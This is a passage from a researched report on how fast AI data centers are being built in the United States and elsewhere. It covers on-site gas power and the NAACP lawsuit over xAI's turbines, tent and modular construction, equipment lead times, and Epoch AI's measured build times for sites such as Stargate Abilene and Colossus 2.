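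The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April 2026. The complaint alleges that xAI and a subsidiary installed and ran 27 turbines in Southaven between August and December 2025 without a permit, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs' lawyers have also spoken of at least 35 unpermitted turbines at "the Colossus site", a count that probably belongs to Memphis. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives the alleged emissions as more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, or 20 times the limit that triggers a full federal review. (SpaceX now owns xAI.)

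xAI replied in June that the turbines were mobile and needed no permit, and that the NAACP had no right to sue. The same month the Justice Department asked to join the case and dismiss it, as Law360's *DOJ Wants NAACP's Air Permit Suit Against XAI Tossed* reported. Judge Debra Brown let the government join in October but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it does have that power, as Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, reported on October 24.

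On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion. She held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan for meeting federal air standards, which undercuts the company's main argument. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law. xAI has also gone to the federal appeals court, where it argued that the military relies on its Grok model for targeting.

The ruling came at least ten months after xAI installed the turbines named in the complaint, and by then the state had already permitted the permanent plant. A company willing to take the legal risk did not have to wait for the permit. The suit did not delay the chips, though it may still cost xAI money and make other states less willing to grant such exemptions.

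### How much on-site power there is

Published totals for on-site power range from 3 GW to 165 GW. American developers had announced more than 115 GW as of October 2026, according to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The same article gives Cleanview's counts of 4.9 GW operating and 15.8 GW under construction. In September, Holbrook and colleagues counted 75 GW of firm equipment orders, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter. In November, EconoTimes reported that BloombergNEF, an energy research group, was tracking 165 GW of proposed gas plants alongside American data centers (*BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers*).

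| What is in the count | Date | GW |
|---|---|---|
| IT power running on on-site generation, US | Expected by end of 2026 | 3 |
| Generators operating, US | October–November 2026 | 4.9 |
| Projects with on-site power as the main supply | July 2026 | 10.6 |
| Generators under construction, US | October–November 2026 | 15.8 |
| Firm equipment orders | September 2026 | 75 |
| Announced on-site plants, US | October 2026 | Over 115 |
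| Gas plants proposed alongside data centers, US | November 2026 | 165 |

These figures can all be right because they describe different things at different stages. The smallest, from Holbrook and colleagues, leaves out cooling and spare generators. The Shackelford County site has 2.3 GW of engines for 1.4 GW of IT power, and at that ratio 4.9 GW of generators would support almost exactly 3 GW of computing. The match may be partly luck, but it suggests the two firms are counting roughly the same plants.

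Operating plants and construction sites total 20.7 GW, so more than 50 GW of the firm orders must be for equipment with no construction site yet. That is plausible because machines take 15 months to several years to arrive. Some of this equipment will never reach a data center, since turbines from failed projects are already on the resale market. At least another 40 GW of the announced plants has no firm equipment order. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* gives Fermi America's Project Matador as an example. The company describes the project as under construction, but satellite images showed no noticeable work for months because the company had not signed a tenant.

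The growth since the summer is harder to interpret. In June, Thomas put the announced total at about 90 GW in *Bypassing the Grid*, with about 2 GW (2.2 percent) operating and 1.1 GW (1.2 percent) under construction. xAI alone accounted for 1.5 GW of the operating capacity, and Thomas expected 2.8 to 3.2 GW by the end of the year. In October, however, Thomas (2026) wrote in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that operating capacity had nearly doubled since the last report and that construction had roughly quadrupled.

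Quadrupling 1.1 GW would give 4.4 GW, far less than 15.8 GW. Cleanview has changed its method and now assigns a status to each generator, so part of the increase probably comes from better counting. It also found one of the country's largest operating on-site plants, in Utah, which had started up with almost no media attention. Even so, on-site power grew faster than Cleanview, the firm that follows it most closely, had expected, and it has spread well beyond xAI.

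### A short-lived bridge or the new standard

Most developers say they eventually want a grid connection. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe most of these sites as running on their own power only while their connection requests wait in the queue. Colossus 1 has already switched to grid power. Vantage Data Centers runs a site in Virginia on eight trailer-sized turbines and plans to connect it later, and Amazon says that GW Ranch will move to the grid as connections become available. Once a site is connected, its generators can serve as backup or be moved to another site.

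An isolated site also has to pay for all of its own spare capacity, which a grid spreads over thousands of customers. Critics such as the energy investor Jigar Shah, quoted by Axios, expect that much of the announced capacity will never be built. Reforms may also let the existing grid serve more sites. Texas adopted rules in 2026 that let a site run at 1,000 MW before new lines are built if it never draws more than, say, 100 MW from the grid and generates the rest itself. The state's grid operator stresses that the rules do not speed up the connection itself.

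The argument that on-site power is becoming standard rests on how much revenue AI companies lose while waiting for the grid. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an isolated power plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and that each gigawatt brings in up to $100 billion a year. At that rate, the plant would pay for itself in about 20 days. The revenue figure describes a very good year for the leading AI companies, but even a tenth of it would repay the plant in six months, long before a typical grid connection. Developers seem to agree. Microsoft signed for more than 5 GW of on-site generation in the first eight months or so of 2026, and Google, long the most reluctant of the large companies, is now installing turbines at a campus in Texas.

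Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at SemiAnalysis forecast that on-site power will supply well over half of new American data center capacity from 2028. Their forecast calls for some caution because SemiAnalysis sells energy data to companies and investors in this market, but the argument rests on the grid running out of capacity, and PJM's shortfall is public. On-site power meant to be temporary can also stay in use longer than planned. Musfika Mishi, an analyst at BloombergNEF, warns of "fossil fuel lock-in", in which owners keep a gas plant running because they have already paid for it.

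An on-site plant lets the chips start early whether it runs for two years until the grid arrives or for twenty, so the dispute matters less for the length of a build than it seems to. A shortage of equipment would limit fast builders, and there the signs are mixed. Turbines are scarce, but Caterpillar is raising its output of large piston engines to nearly three times the 2024 level, and the engine maker INNIO plans to go from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW by 2030. Some sites will never need a grid connection. Meta, for example, has designed its Ohio campus to stay off the PJM grid permanently.

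## Converted factories, tents and prefabricated parts

Once developers can get power within a year or so, constructing the building often becomes the slowest part of the project. They have shortened this stage by moving into vacant factories, putting up tents and ordering large parts of the data center ready-made.

How much time each method can save depends on how long each stage normally takes. In *The Wild Wild West Of LEGO Datacenters*, a SemiAnalysis report, Bontigui, Wen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate that a conventional 50 MW hall needs 12 to 13 months for permits, then 18 to 24 months from groundbreaking until it is ready for servers. The table combines their stage lengths with the effect of each method.

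| Stage | Usual length (months) | Vacant factory | Tent | Factory-made modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permits | 12–13 | Sometimes shorter | No change | Little change |
| Groundwork | 4–6 | Mostly unnecessary | Little change | Little change |
| Shell | 2.5–4.5 | Unnecessary | Shorter | Shorter with factory-made walls and frames |
| Installing power and cooling | 7–11 | No change | No change | Mostly moves to the factory |
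| Testing | 3–8 | No change | No change | Partly overlaps with deliveries |

Installing power and cooling equipment takes about as long as the groundwork and shell together, and using an old factory or a tent doesn't shorten that step. Builders therefore combine these methods with prefabrication. Meta's tents, for example, use prefabricated power and cooling units.

### Vacant factories and unused power connections

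At the midpoints of these ranges, using a vacant factory saves about 8.5 of 22 months. xAI needed about four months at Colossus, including the racks, so the existing building accounts for roughly half of the approximately 18 months it saved, and faster work inside accounts for the rest.

Nebius, which rents out AI chips, is using the same method in Béthune, France, where it is moving into a former Bridgestone tire plant. Reusing the building avoids some of the shell construction and permitting. A partner company handles the land, power supply and construction, while Nebius handles the chips, racks and network.

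The most valuable thing on an old industrial site can be its power connection. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, a utility built one of the country's largest substations for Foxconn, the Taiwanese manufacturer, which then abandoned plans for a giant screen factory. Microsoft built its Fairwater data center there, and it now runs more than 350 MW of AI computing, The Information reported. Microsoft still had to build new halls, so the site shortened the wait for power but didn't reduce construction work. Bitcoin mines offer a similar shortcut because they already have approved grid connections, substations and transformers, according to TBPN Digest's *SemiAnalysis on the AI power crisis* (2026), a summary of an interview with a SemiAnalysis analyst.

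A builder who converts an old building has to accept its floors and layout. Liquid-cooled racks are heavy, and newer chips need stronger floors and denser power equipment than older ones, according to Bisnow's *With Speed At A Premium, Big Tech Data Centers Are Going Modular*. A factory that suits one generation of chips may need expensive work to suit the next.

### Meta's tents

Fast Company's *Meta is using tents to build its giant AI data centers* quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saying in July 2025 that he did not want his engineers to "just take four years to build these concrete buildings". Meta instead began putting up long halls of waterproof fabric on aluminum frames. Each covers about 125,000 square feet, a sixth of the floor space of the Colossus factory. Eighteen of these tents are at Prometheus, Meta's campus in New Albany, Ohio, among leased buildings and ordinary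 data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Cleanview's *Meta's Data Center Strategy and the Mad Max Phase* counts three tent sites in all, including one in Tennessee.

Three months is a fair estimate for putting up a tent, counting only the structure. Cleanview's *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big* described the city permits for five Meta tents in the fall of 2025, when satellite images already showed all five standing. Meta therefore started them between April and June 2025 and had them up by about September. The three-month figure comes from a June 2026 Tom's Hardware article, *Meta putting up tents across the US to house AI servers*, which relied on Cleanview's reading of the permits and satellite images. The article almost certainly gives the wrong year, since it reported that Meta had started the five tents in April 2026 and already completed them.

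The chips started running much later. In January 2026 the power and cooling equipment stood beside the five tents but was not fully installed, and in May Epoch AI judged that none of the tents was operating. Infrared drone video from August 31 showed heat coming from the roof vents of four of them. The first tents therefore took 11 to 17 months to build. According to TBPN Digest, the plain rectangular building that Meta used before took 12 to 15 months, and the target for the tents was six. So far, the tents have not been clearly faster to build than the design they replaced. Cleanview claims that they halve the build time, but it compares them with the first five buildings on the campus, which took two to three years.

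Power probably explains most of the delay. When SemiAnalysis first reported on the tents in July 2025, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that the tents drew on Meta's existing substations. Epoch AI now links them to adjacent gas plants that the energy company Williams is building. On August 31, 139 MW of the southern plant's 200 MW of turbines were running, along with four of the six tents beside it. Twelve more tents to the north looked finished, but none was operating. Epoch AI expected six of those to start by the end of November 2026 and the other six in July 2028, when a third power plant should be ready. It calls the 2028 date conservative, but if it holds, those last six tents would stand unused for almost two years.

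The first four tents added about 117,000 H100-equivalents and 103 MW of IT power, or roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents and 26 MW each. Four tents of this size would exceed a legal limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Meta gave up some redundancy for speed, which Data Centre Magazine (2026) calls a calculated trade. When Patel and colleagues described the tents, they had no backup diesel generators, and Patel and colleagues expected that Meta might have to stop computing there on the hottest summer days, when the grid is short of power. A site that runs on its own gas plants avoids that problem but has no grid to fall back on. By March 2026 Meta had installed batteries next to the southern plant.

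The fabric also won't last as long as steel or concrete, and Bontigui and colleagues note that Meta does not intend it to protect the equipment for decades. Its shorter life is less of a problem because owners write off AI chips over about five years, and a tent that lasts that long may outlast the chips inside it.

### Factory-made modules

*Prefabrication* means that a factory makes a part and ships it ready to install. A *module* is a complete unit that crews bolt into place, such as an electrical room with its equipment already wired and tested. The factory can build modules while site crews are still pouring foundations, and most of the time saved comes from this overlap.

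A 50 MW hall normally takes about 600,000 hours of electrical and mechanical work on site. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that modules cut those hours by 63 percent, and the hours licensed electricians work by 85 percent. A fully modular hall would be ready in 12 to 18 months, about 36 percent sooner than one that crews assemble entirely on site. Most builders already buy some equipment preassembled, and the time saved compared with that practice is about 30 percent.

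Vendors advertise much larger savings. Vertiv claims up to 85 percent for one product, but this covers only the overhead power lines and the panels that separate hot and cold air. Schneider Electric's 60 percent covers only power and cooling modules. Giga Energy claims to finish a whole site in 8 to 10 months, according to *How Giga builds AI-ready data centers in 9 months* (Eusterman, 2026). The company spends one month on design and five on factory work. Site work overlaps with the end of the factory stage, and the last three months are for testing and installing racks. Other vendors count only the time after the groundwork, and Bontigui and colleagues found that some six-to-nine-month schedules depend on cutting the tests short.

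Operators also report large time savings. An Oracle hardware manager told a Bisnow conference in April 2026 that construction time had fallen from two years to about 30 weeks "purely because of modularizing every single component". He did not say when the 30 weeks start or end, and he was describing the best case for a method Oracle had just adopted.

Factory-made walls and frames also shorten the time it takes to build the shell. Crusoe used about 672 wall panels for each building at the Stargate campus in Abilene. A factory made them in under 40 days, crews put up 15 to 20 a day, and each building was weatherproof in under eight weeks. Compass, which builds data centers to rent out, can put up a frame and roof in 18 to 21 days. So a permanent building can go up about as fast as a tent once its foundations are in place.

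Modules are slightly cheaper overall, at about $13.5 million per megawatt compared with $14.6 million. The module maker adds its own profit margin, but the savings on labor are larger. The main drawback is less flexibility, because the builder has to settle the design before the factory starts, and a special request can add about eight weeks. Chips change so fast that a module can be out of date within months of leaving the factory.

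Modules are also hard to move. One of Schneider's power modules weighs 50,000 pounds, and a load wider than about 16 feet needs a bridge review of 7 to 21 days in each state it crosses. Some operators and contractors told SemiAnalysis that modules had proved unreliable, and repairs on site can use up the time saved by building them in a factory.

### Fit-out and the 19 days at Colossus

In an ordinary fit-out, crews hang power lines and cable trays above the rows, run water pipes from the cooling plant and install the pumps that feed the racks. They then roll in the racks and connect them to power, water and the network. Rack makers deliver the racks wired and tested, so most of the slow work is in the hall around them.

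Amazon is moving that work to factories as well. Its Project Houdini replaces the hand-built hall with units about 45 feet long that arrive with power, cabling, lighting and fire protection already installed. According to internal documents obtained by Business Insider and described in Shopifreaks' *Amazon's internal Project Houdini aims to cut data center construction* (2026), this cuts the work from 15 weeks to two or three and saves up to 50,000 electrician hours per data center. Bontigui and colleagues give the same number per module, which is hard to believe, since a dozen modules would then save all 600,000 hours in a 50 MW hall. Amazon's target is about 25 weeks from the start of construction to the first server room.

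Testing is harder to move off site. A factory can prove that one module works on its own, but the grid supply, generators and batteries are connected only on site. Crews have to start each system, run it under load, and then run them all together while simulating failures. The slowest step is usually checking that every panel and sensor reports correctly to the building's control system. Builders save time by testing the first modules while later ones are still arriving.

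Epoch AI's 150 days include interior work, so the closer comparison at Colossus is the whole conversion, which took 82 to 109 days. The 19 days from first rack to training cover only the last part of that work. If Musk's dates are right, crews had already spent about nine weeks preparing the factory when the first rack arrived.

The 150 days are also a default, which Epoch AI replaces when it has better evidence. Epoch AI records that Meta's two buildings in Temple, Texas, were probably running on December 9, 2025, 24 days after a satellite image showed them complete from outside with all their equipment. At Meta's site in Gallatin, Tennessee, the wait after structural completion was about six months, although Epoch AI's *Meta Gallatin* used that delay as part of its evidence that the building was operating. Houdini could make the default too long for new Amazon buildings. If the 15 weeks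 it shortens all fall within the 150 days, about 60 to 65 days would remain, and an analyst using the default would predict a start date for the chips that is nearly three months too late.

### Waiting for equipment, workers and chips

Finishing the building sooner saves no time if other essential parts of the data center aren't ready, and much of the electrical equipment takes longer to arrive than a modular hall takes to build.

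Large *power transformers* connect a site's substation to the grid, and smaller *pad-mounted* ones stand beside the halls. *Switchgear* is the set of breakers and switches that distributes power and cuts it off in a fault. Some of the waits below come from the research firms Wood Mackenzie (*Mind the gap*) and Rystad Energy (*Grid Equipment Market Outlook*), and from PwC analysts quoted by pv magazine (2026). Two come from suppliers, in Giga Energy's *Lead time delays for data centers* and Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026).

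| Equipment | Wait | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Power transformers, average | 128 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
| Power transformers, most units | Over 12 months | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| Power transformers, largest | Over 24 months | Rystad Energy, 2026 |
| Power transformers, high capacity | Up to 4 years | PwC in pv magazine, May 2026 |
| Transformers for power plants | 143 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
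| Pad-mounted transformers | Over 40 weeks | Giga Energy, a vendor |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | Wood Mackenzie, second quarter of 2025 |
| Switchgear and transformers for modules | 12–18 months | Bontigui and colleagues, July 2026 |
| High-voltage terminals for transformers | 2 years | A supplier in Patel, September 2026 |
| Vertiv's modules | Over 12 months | Bontigui and colleagues, July 2026 |

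A site with its own gas plant can do without the grid's transformers, but a large plant needs its own transformers, which have the longest average wait in the Wood Mackenzie survey.

Forecasts differ on whether the shortage will ease. Rystad Energy expects a wave of new transformer factories in 2026, with the United States in the lead. But researchers at Johns Hopkins University found that the supply of transformers and other grid equipment could fall well behind demand as early as 2027, with acute shortages by 2030, as *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) reported in November. Data centers could account for up to two thirds of the gap (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). Hubbell, an equipment supplier, reported in October that data center purchases of electrical equipment were up 80 percent since 2025 (Penrod, 2026, *Data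 center purchases of electrical equipment up 80% since 2025*).

Bontigui and colleagues think the industry can solve most of its bottlenecks, with skilled labor as the exception. Electricians do 30 to 40 percent of the work on a data center, and they expect a shortage of electricians from 2027, worst in states such as Texas and Ohio. Crusoe raised wages by 30 percent to attract workers to Abilene, where more than 9,000 worked at the peak. With modules, a site needs fewer electricians, but crews still have to do the groundwork, connect the modules and run the final tests.

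Epoch AI assumes that about three months pass between a chip's sale and its first use. It also estimates that servers and networking make up $26 billion of the $38 billion cost of a gigawatt of IT power, so builders have good reason not to take delivery before they can use the chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that idle chips lose about $500,000 in value per megawatt each month, or $25 million a month for a 50 MW hall.

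Large builders can avoid much of the wait for electrical equipment by ordering it before they need it. QTS, a data center developer, keeps about 7 million square feet of warehouses in Kansas, where it stores switchgear, cooling equipment and backup power systems for future buildings. This shortens construction, but the equipment still takes as long to arrive after it is ordered.

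## Measured build times at Stargate, Colossus 2 and other sites

Most of the build times so far come from builders or their suppliers, who choose their own start and end points. Epoch AI dates every site by the same rules, so its figures are the best available for comparing sites. Among the largest sites now running, the time from clearing the land to the first chips ranged from eight months to almost three and a half years.

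### How Epoch AI dates a build

Epoch AI looks for three dates at each site. The first is when satellite images or local permits first show land clearing or construction. The second is when there is the earliest sign that a building is running, either from documents or from images of a finished building with its cooling and power equipment in place. The third is when the whole campus reaches 1 GW of facility power.

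Start dates should be accurate to within a few weeks, because low-resolution satellite images arrive about every three days and only clouds block the view. People disagree more about what counts as a start. Epoch AI saw land clearing at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, in February 2024. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) dates construction from September 2024 and reports seven buildings running seven months later. By Epoch AI's dates, the same seven buildings took 16 months. Obando's *Walbridge breaks ground on $16B Stargate data center* (2026) reported a groundbreaking in Michigan in June, three months after a satellite image had shown foundation work there.

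It is harder to date when a site first operates, because some companies call a site operational when it draws power and others when a cluster is online. Without a company statement, Epoch AI assumes by default that operation starts 150 days after the roof is finished, or judges by how busy the site looks. In its April 17, 2026 report on the Stargate program, it estimated that four buildings were running at Abilene, Texas. Five days later Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational there, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI has since moved its estimated start date for the other two to late May.

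The recorded date at which a site reaches 1 GW also depends on estimates of its power. Epoch AI believes that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Permits and clear images are available only at intervals, so a site may already be at 1.2 or 1.5 GW when the records first show it above 1 GW.

The dates below come from Epoch AI's pages *Colossus 2*, *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* and *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, and from its page on Meta's Prometheus campus. Most of these pages give IT power, so the 1 GW dates depend on Epoch AI's usual ratios of facility power to IT power. An F marks a forecast.

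| Site | Land cleared | First operation | 1 GW of facility power | Months to first operation | Months to 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | Feb 2025 | Oct 2025 | June 2026 | 8 | 16 |
| New Carlisle | Feb 2024 | June 2025 | Mar 2026 | 16 | 25 |
| Stargate Abilene | May 2024 | Sept 2025 | Nov 2026 | 16 | 29 |
| Stargate UAE | June 2025 | Dec 2026 (F) | By Jan 2028 (F) | 18 | Up to 31 |
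| Stargate Shackelford | Aug 2025 | Aug 2027 (F) | Mar 2028 (F) | 24 | 31 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Apr 2023 | Oct 2025 | Not planned | 30 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | July 2023 | Apr 2026 | May 2028 (F) | 33 | 58 |
| Meta Prometheus | Apr 2022 | Sept 2025 | July 2027 (F) | 41 | 63 |

The slowest sites are also the oldest. Meta cleared the first land at Prometheus seven months before the release of ChatGPT, before companies were rushing to house AI chips, and Microsoft started both Fairwater sites in 2023.

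Epoch AI's forecasts have tended to be too early. In November 2025, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) listed five sites likely to reach 1 GW between January and July 2026. New Carlisle reached that level about two months late, and Colossus 2 and Abilene about four months late. Prometheus is now 14 months behind its forecast. Fairwater Atlanta stands at about 760 MW of facility power, and Epoch AI no longer projects any growth there. Anyone who planned around these forecasts would have expected the computing capacity too soon, which is safer for an inspector than expecting it too late.

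### Stargate Abilene

Stargate is a $500 billion program to build data centers for OpenAI, with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank as partners. Its first site is the Abilene campus, where Crusoe planned eight buildings of about 147 MW each, including 103 MW of IT power.

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings on May 31, 2024. Unlike most empty land, the site had a 200 MW substation, built in 2022 and expanded in 2024. It could supply both buildings, so they didn't have to wait for the campus's 1 GW substation, which was still unfinished when the first building started. By late June 2025 the first building had its chillers, and Oracle had begun delivering racks. Epoch AI estimates that the building was fully operational around September 26, 2025, about 16 months after clearing began.

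*The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, gives a shorter time, stating that OpenAI energized the first phase, with 147 MW, in 13 months. Thirteen months after the clearing is the end of June 2025, when the racks were arriving. The 13 months therefore probably end when the building had power, and the other three were spent installing some 50,000 chips and getting them to work.

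The campus's second building started running in December 2025 and the next two around May 2026. On September 10, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings with 618 MW, or 75 percent of the total. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1, bringing the campus to 824 MW of IT power and about a million H100-equivalents at a cost of $31 billion. The first building took 16 months, and the other seven took another 13 because crews worked on several buildings at once.

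### The later Stargate sites

Six more American sites were under way by April 2026, but none had any computing capacity yet, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026).

| Site | Work began | Main power source | Early schedule | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | Q3 2025 | On-site gas | First building in late 2026 | Chips running in August 2027 |
| Milam County, Texas | Q3 2025 | Mostly on-site | First building in October 2026 | Steel frame and part of a roof by March 2026 |
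| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Q4 2025 | On-site gas | Operation in late 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Q4 2025 | Grid and batteries | Whole site in late 2028 | Foundations in March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Q4 2025 | Grid | Part of 1.5 GW by 2027, with Milam | Some cleared land |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Q1 2026 | Grid | Second half of 2027 | No approval yet for the grid connection |

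The three sites with on-site power were the ones on an accelerated schedule. Shackelford is the clearest test of that schedule because it has no grid connection to wait for. According to Cleanview, the developer, Vantage, announced the campus in August 2025, broke ground in December and aimed to have the first building live in the second half of 2026. A state filing lists February 2027 as that building's completion date, and Epoch AI adds six months for installation and testing. Part of the gap between Vantage's and Epoch AI's dates arises because Vantage's date was for handing over a finished building, but the handover still looks several months late.

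SoftBank's energy subsidiary, SB Energy, describes the Milam site as a "fast-build" and plans to pay for and build most of the generation and storage itself. Milam's first building was further along in March than Shackelford's was in April, though work at the two sites began in the same quarter. Regulatory filings give October 2026 as the delivery date for the Milam building, 13 to 15 months after work started. OpenAI announced that Milam and Lordstown could together reach 1.5 GW by 2027. That target looks unattainable, since Epoch AI expects Milam to be complete only in late 2028 and saw no large-scale data center construction at Lordstown.

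Project Jupiter in New Mexico has slipped furthest, after the permit and gas pipeline problems described earlier, and forecasts for it have moved in both directions. In June 2026 Oracle told investors it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, while SemiAnalysis moved first power to 2029. By September SemiAnalysis expected full power in mid-2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, updated that month, projects the full site for late 2028. A week later Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, reported that Oracle had sent the notice over the energy delays. A force majeure notice is a claim that events outside a party's control excuse it from a contract.

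Grid-connected sites can face delays too. Port Washington may miss its 2027 start because the regulator has not approved the power lines and equipment it needs, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (*Крупный ИИ ЦОД Oracle в Висконсине не хотят подключать к электросети*, 2026). In August OpenAI had to delay another project, a $20 billion data center near the Georgia coast, because of a problem with the utility (Skibell, *OpenAI forced to delay plans for $20B data center in Georgia*, 2026). That site would use three times as much electricity as the city of Atlanta.

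Abilene is still the only Stargate campus known to be running. Epoch AI projects that Shackelford's first building will take eight months longer than Abilene's, although the same companies are behind both and the sites are only 20 km apart. Abilene had a substation at the start, but an entire power plant had to be ordered for Shackelford.

### Colossus 2

xAI's second Memphis site is the fastest build of its size on record. Crews began clearing land beside an existing building on February 28, 2025. By September 8 they had installed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but had not fully connected the gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi. That probably explains Bisnow's figure of 200 MW after six months, which matches the cooling equipment better than the running chips. By October 19 the turbines looked connected, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster from then, 233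 days after the clearing.

The stock-market filing of SpaceX, which owns xAI, lists about 110,000 GB200 processors in that cluster, with 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers alone. Multiplying by 1.14 to include storage and networking gives 239 MW of IT power, or 278,000 H100-equivalents.

The next steps came faster:

| Date | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | Months since clearing |
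|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 | 278,000 | 8 |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 | 556,000 | 13 |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 | 1,112,000 | 16 |
| Late November 2026 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 21 |

In ten weeks between April and June, xAI added 456 MW of IT power, more than the capacity of four Abilene buildings. Much of the preparation had happened earlier. In January, satellite images showed one large set of cooling fans almost complete and two more under construction. A third building, which had half a roof in June, is due to bring the site to 1,531 MW in early 2027.

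The June figure is a well-supported estimate. The SpaceX filing describes that phase as at least 220,000 more processors and over 400 MW. Epoch AI then checked the estimate against the equipment on site, which could cool about 850 MW of IT power and supply about 900 MW. Both numbers are slightly below the estimated 946 MW but well within the usual error.

The first cluster at Colossus 2 took almost twice the 122 days that xAI reported for Colossus 1. At both sites, xAI reused a building and ran turbines without waiting for a permit. Another company with enough money and tolerance for legal risk could do the same.

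### What the Carnegie averages measure

For their economic model of data centers, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated a typical build time for an American project. They took the 23 American sites that Epoch AI listed in April 2026 and dropped three, including Prometheus, that had no start date at the time. They grouped the other 20 by main power source and averaged the time from start to first operational phase. Sites that relied on their own generators averaged 13 months, and sites that relied on the grid averaged 25.

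They then raised both figures by five months, to 18 and 30 months, without using a formula. They argued that interconnection queues had grown since the earliest of these projects, that Epoch AI may tend to choose unusually large and fast sites, and that some of its sites were not representative, such as Colossus 1, which ran turbines before it had air permits. Industry sources had also quoted them 12 to 18 months for projects with on-site power, and they admitted "an inclination to stay on the cautious side".

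Epoch AI's selection rules support part of this concern. They favor the sites with the most computing capacity and include a planned site only if construction has started and it has a good chance of being finished, so stalled projects mostly drop out of the average. Missing start dates also affected the averages. Epoch AI now has a start date for Prometheus, whose build time of 41 months would have raised the average of whichever group it joined. The 20 sites also include some that had not started up, so the averages rest partly on Epoch AI's forecasts, which have tended to be too early.

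The adjusted figures are averages inflated by caution, which is reasonable for estimating how long an ordinary 100 MW project would take, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues wanted to do. But a sample of large, fast projects is the right one for a government worried about a forbidden cluster, which wants to know how quickly a rich and determined builder could finish one. Even 13 months is too long an estimate for that purpose, since Colossus 2 took eight.

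The averages for on-site and grid power differ by twelve months both before and after the adjustment, so the difference is more reliable than either average. But on-site power did not cause the whole difference, because the builders who chose it were also in the greatest hurry.

Builders also have strong reasons to keep aiming for the faster build time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data center about $550 million over its life. They calculate that a company should be willing to pay double the normal American price for electricity if that gets the site running a year sooner.

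### Other countries

The Carnegie model, which covers ten countries, uses a build time of 24 months for the United States, the midpoint of 18 and 30. Its estimates are 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany. The stated confidence in the figures outside the United States is only moderate to low, because they are often based on two or three reference projects.

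Grid access explains much of the ranking. In the Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI sites first. Germany has one of the most congested grids in Europe, and some developers are reportedly looking at Belgium instead. A grid connection takes about three years in Scotland and can take five or more in the rest of Britain. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American build times would be closer to Germany's if developers could not generate their own power.

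The start date used to measure build time matters as much here as it does in Indiana. The paper contrasts Abilene's 13 months with the six years that the company Colt took in Mumbai, but the six years are counted from the land purchase. The paper's appendix bases its estimate of Indian build times mainly on two Colt projects that take about three and a half years. Much of the gap between Mumbai and Abilene is therefore lead time that the Abilene figure leaves out.

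The Emirates' figure is also optimistic if the country's main projects are a guide. Economy Middle East's *Khazna to build MENA region's first AI-optimized data center in Ajman* reported that crews had broken ground at Ajman, but the site is now more than a year behind its 15-month schedule. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE in December 2026, 18 months after clearing. That would be quick, but the forecast is based on a satellite image from November 2025 and a comparison with Ajman. The Carnegie estimate also leaves out the war in Iran, which its authors think could add six months to a year.

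China is not among the ten countries, and there is no comparable measurement of its build times. Most of the indirect evidence suggests that it builds quickly. Its government can override local opposition and speed up permits, and the country generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judge that China has more than enough land and power for every chip it can plausibly make. According to SemiAnalysis, China has been using prefabricated data centers for some time.

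Chips are the main constraint on China's AI clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate China's output of AI chips in 2026 at 1 to 2 percent of the American total. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2. That puts the Huawei site at 80,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A country with spare buildings and power could bring a large cluster into use quickly if the chips became available, so the slow growth of China's clusters so far is not evidence that China builds data centers slowly.

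### Late projects and disputed capacity

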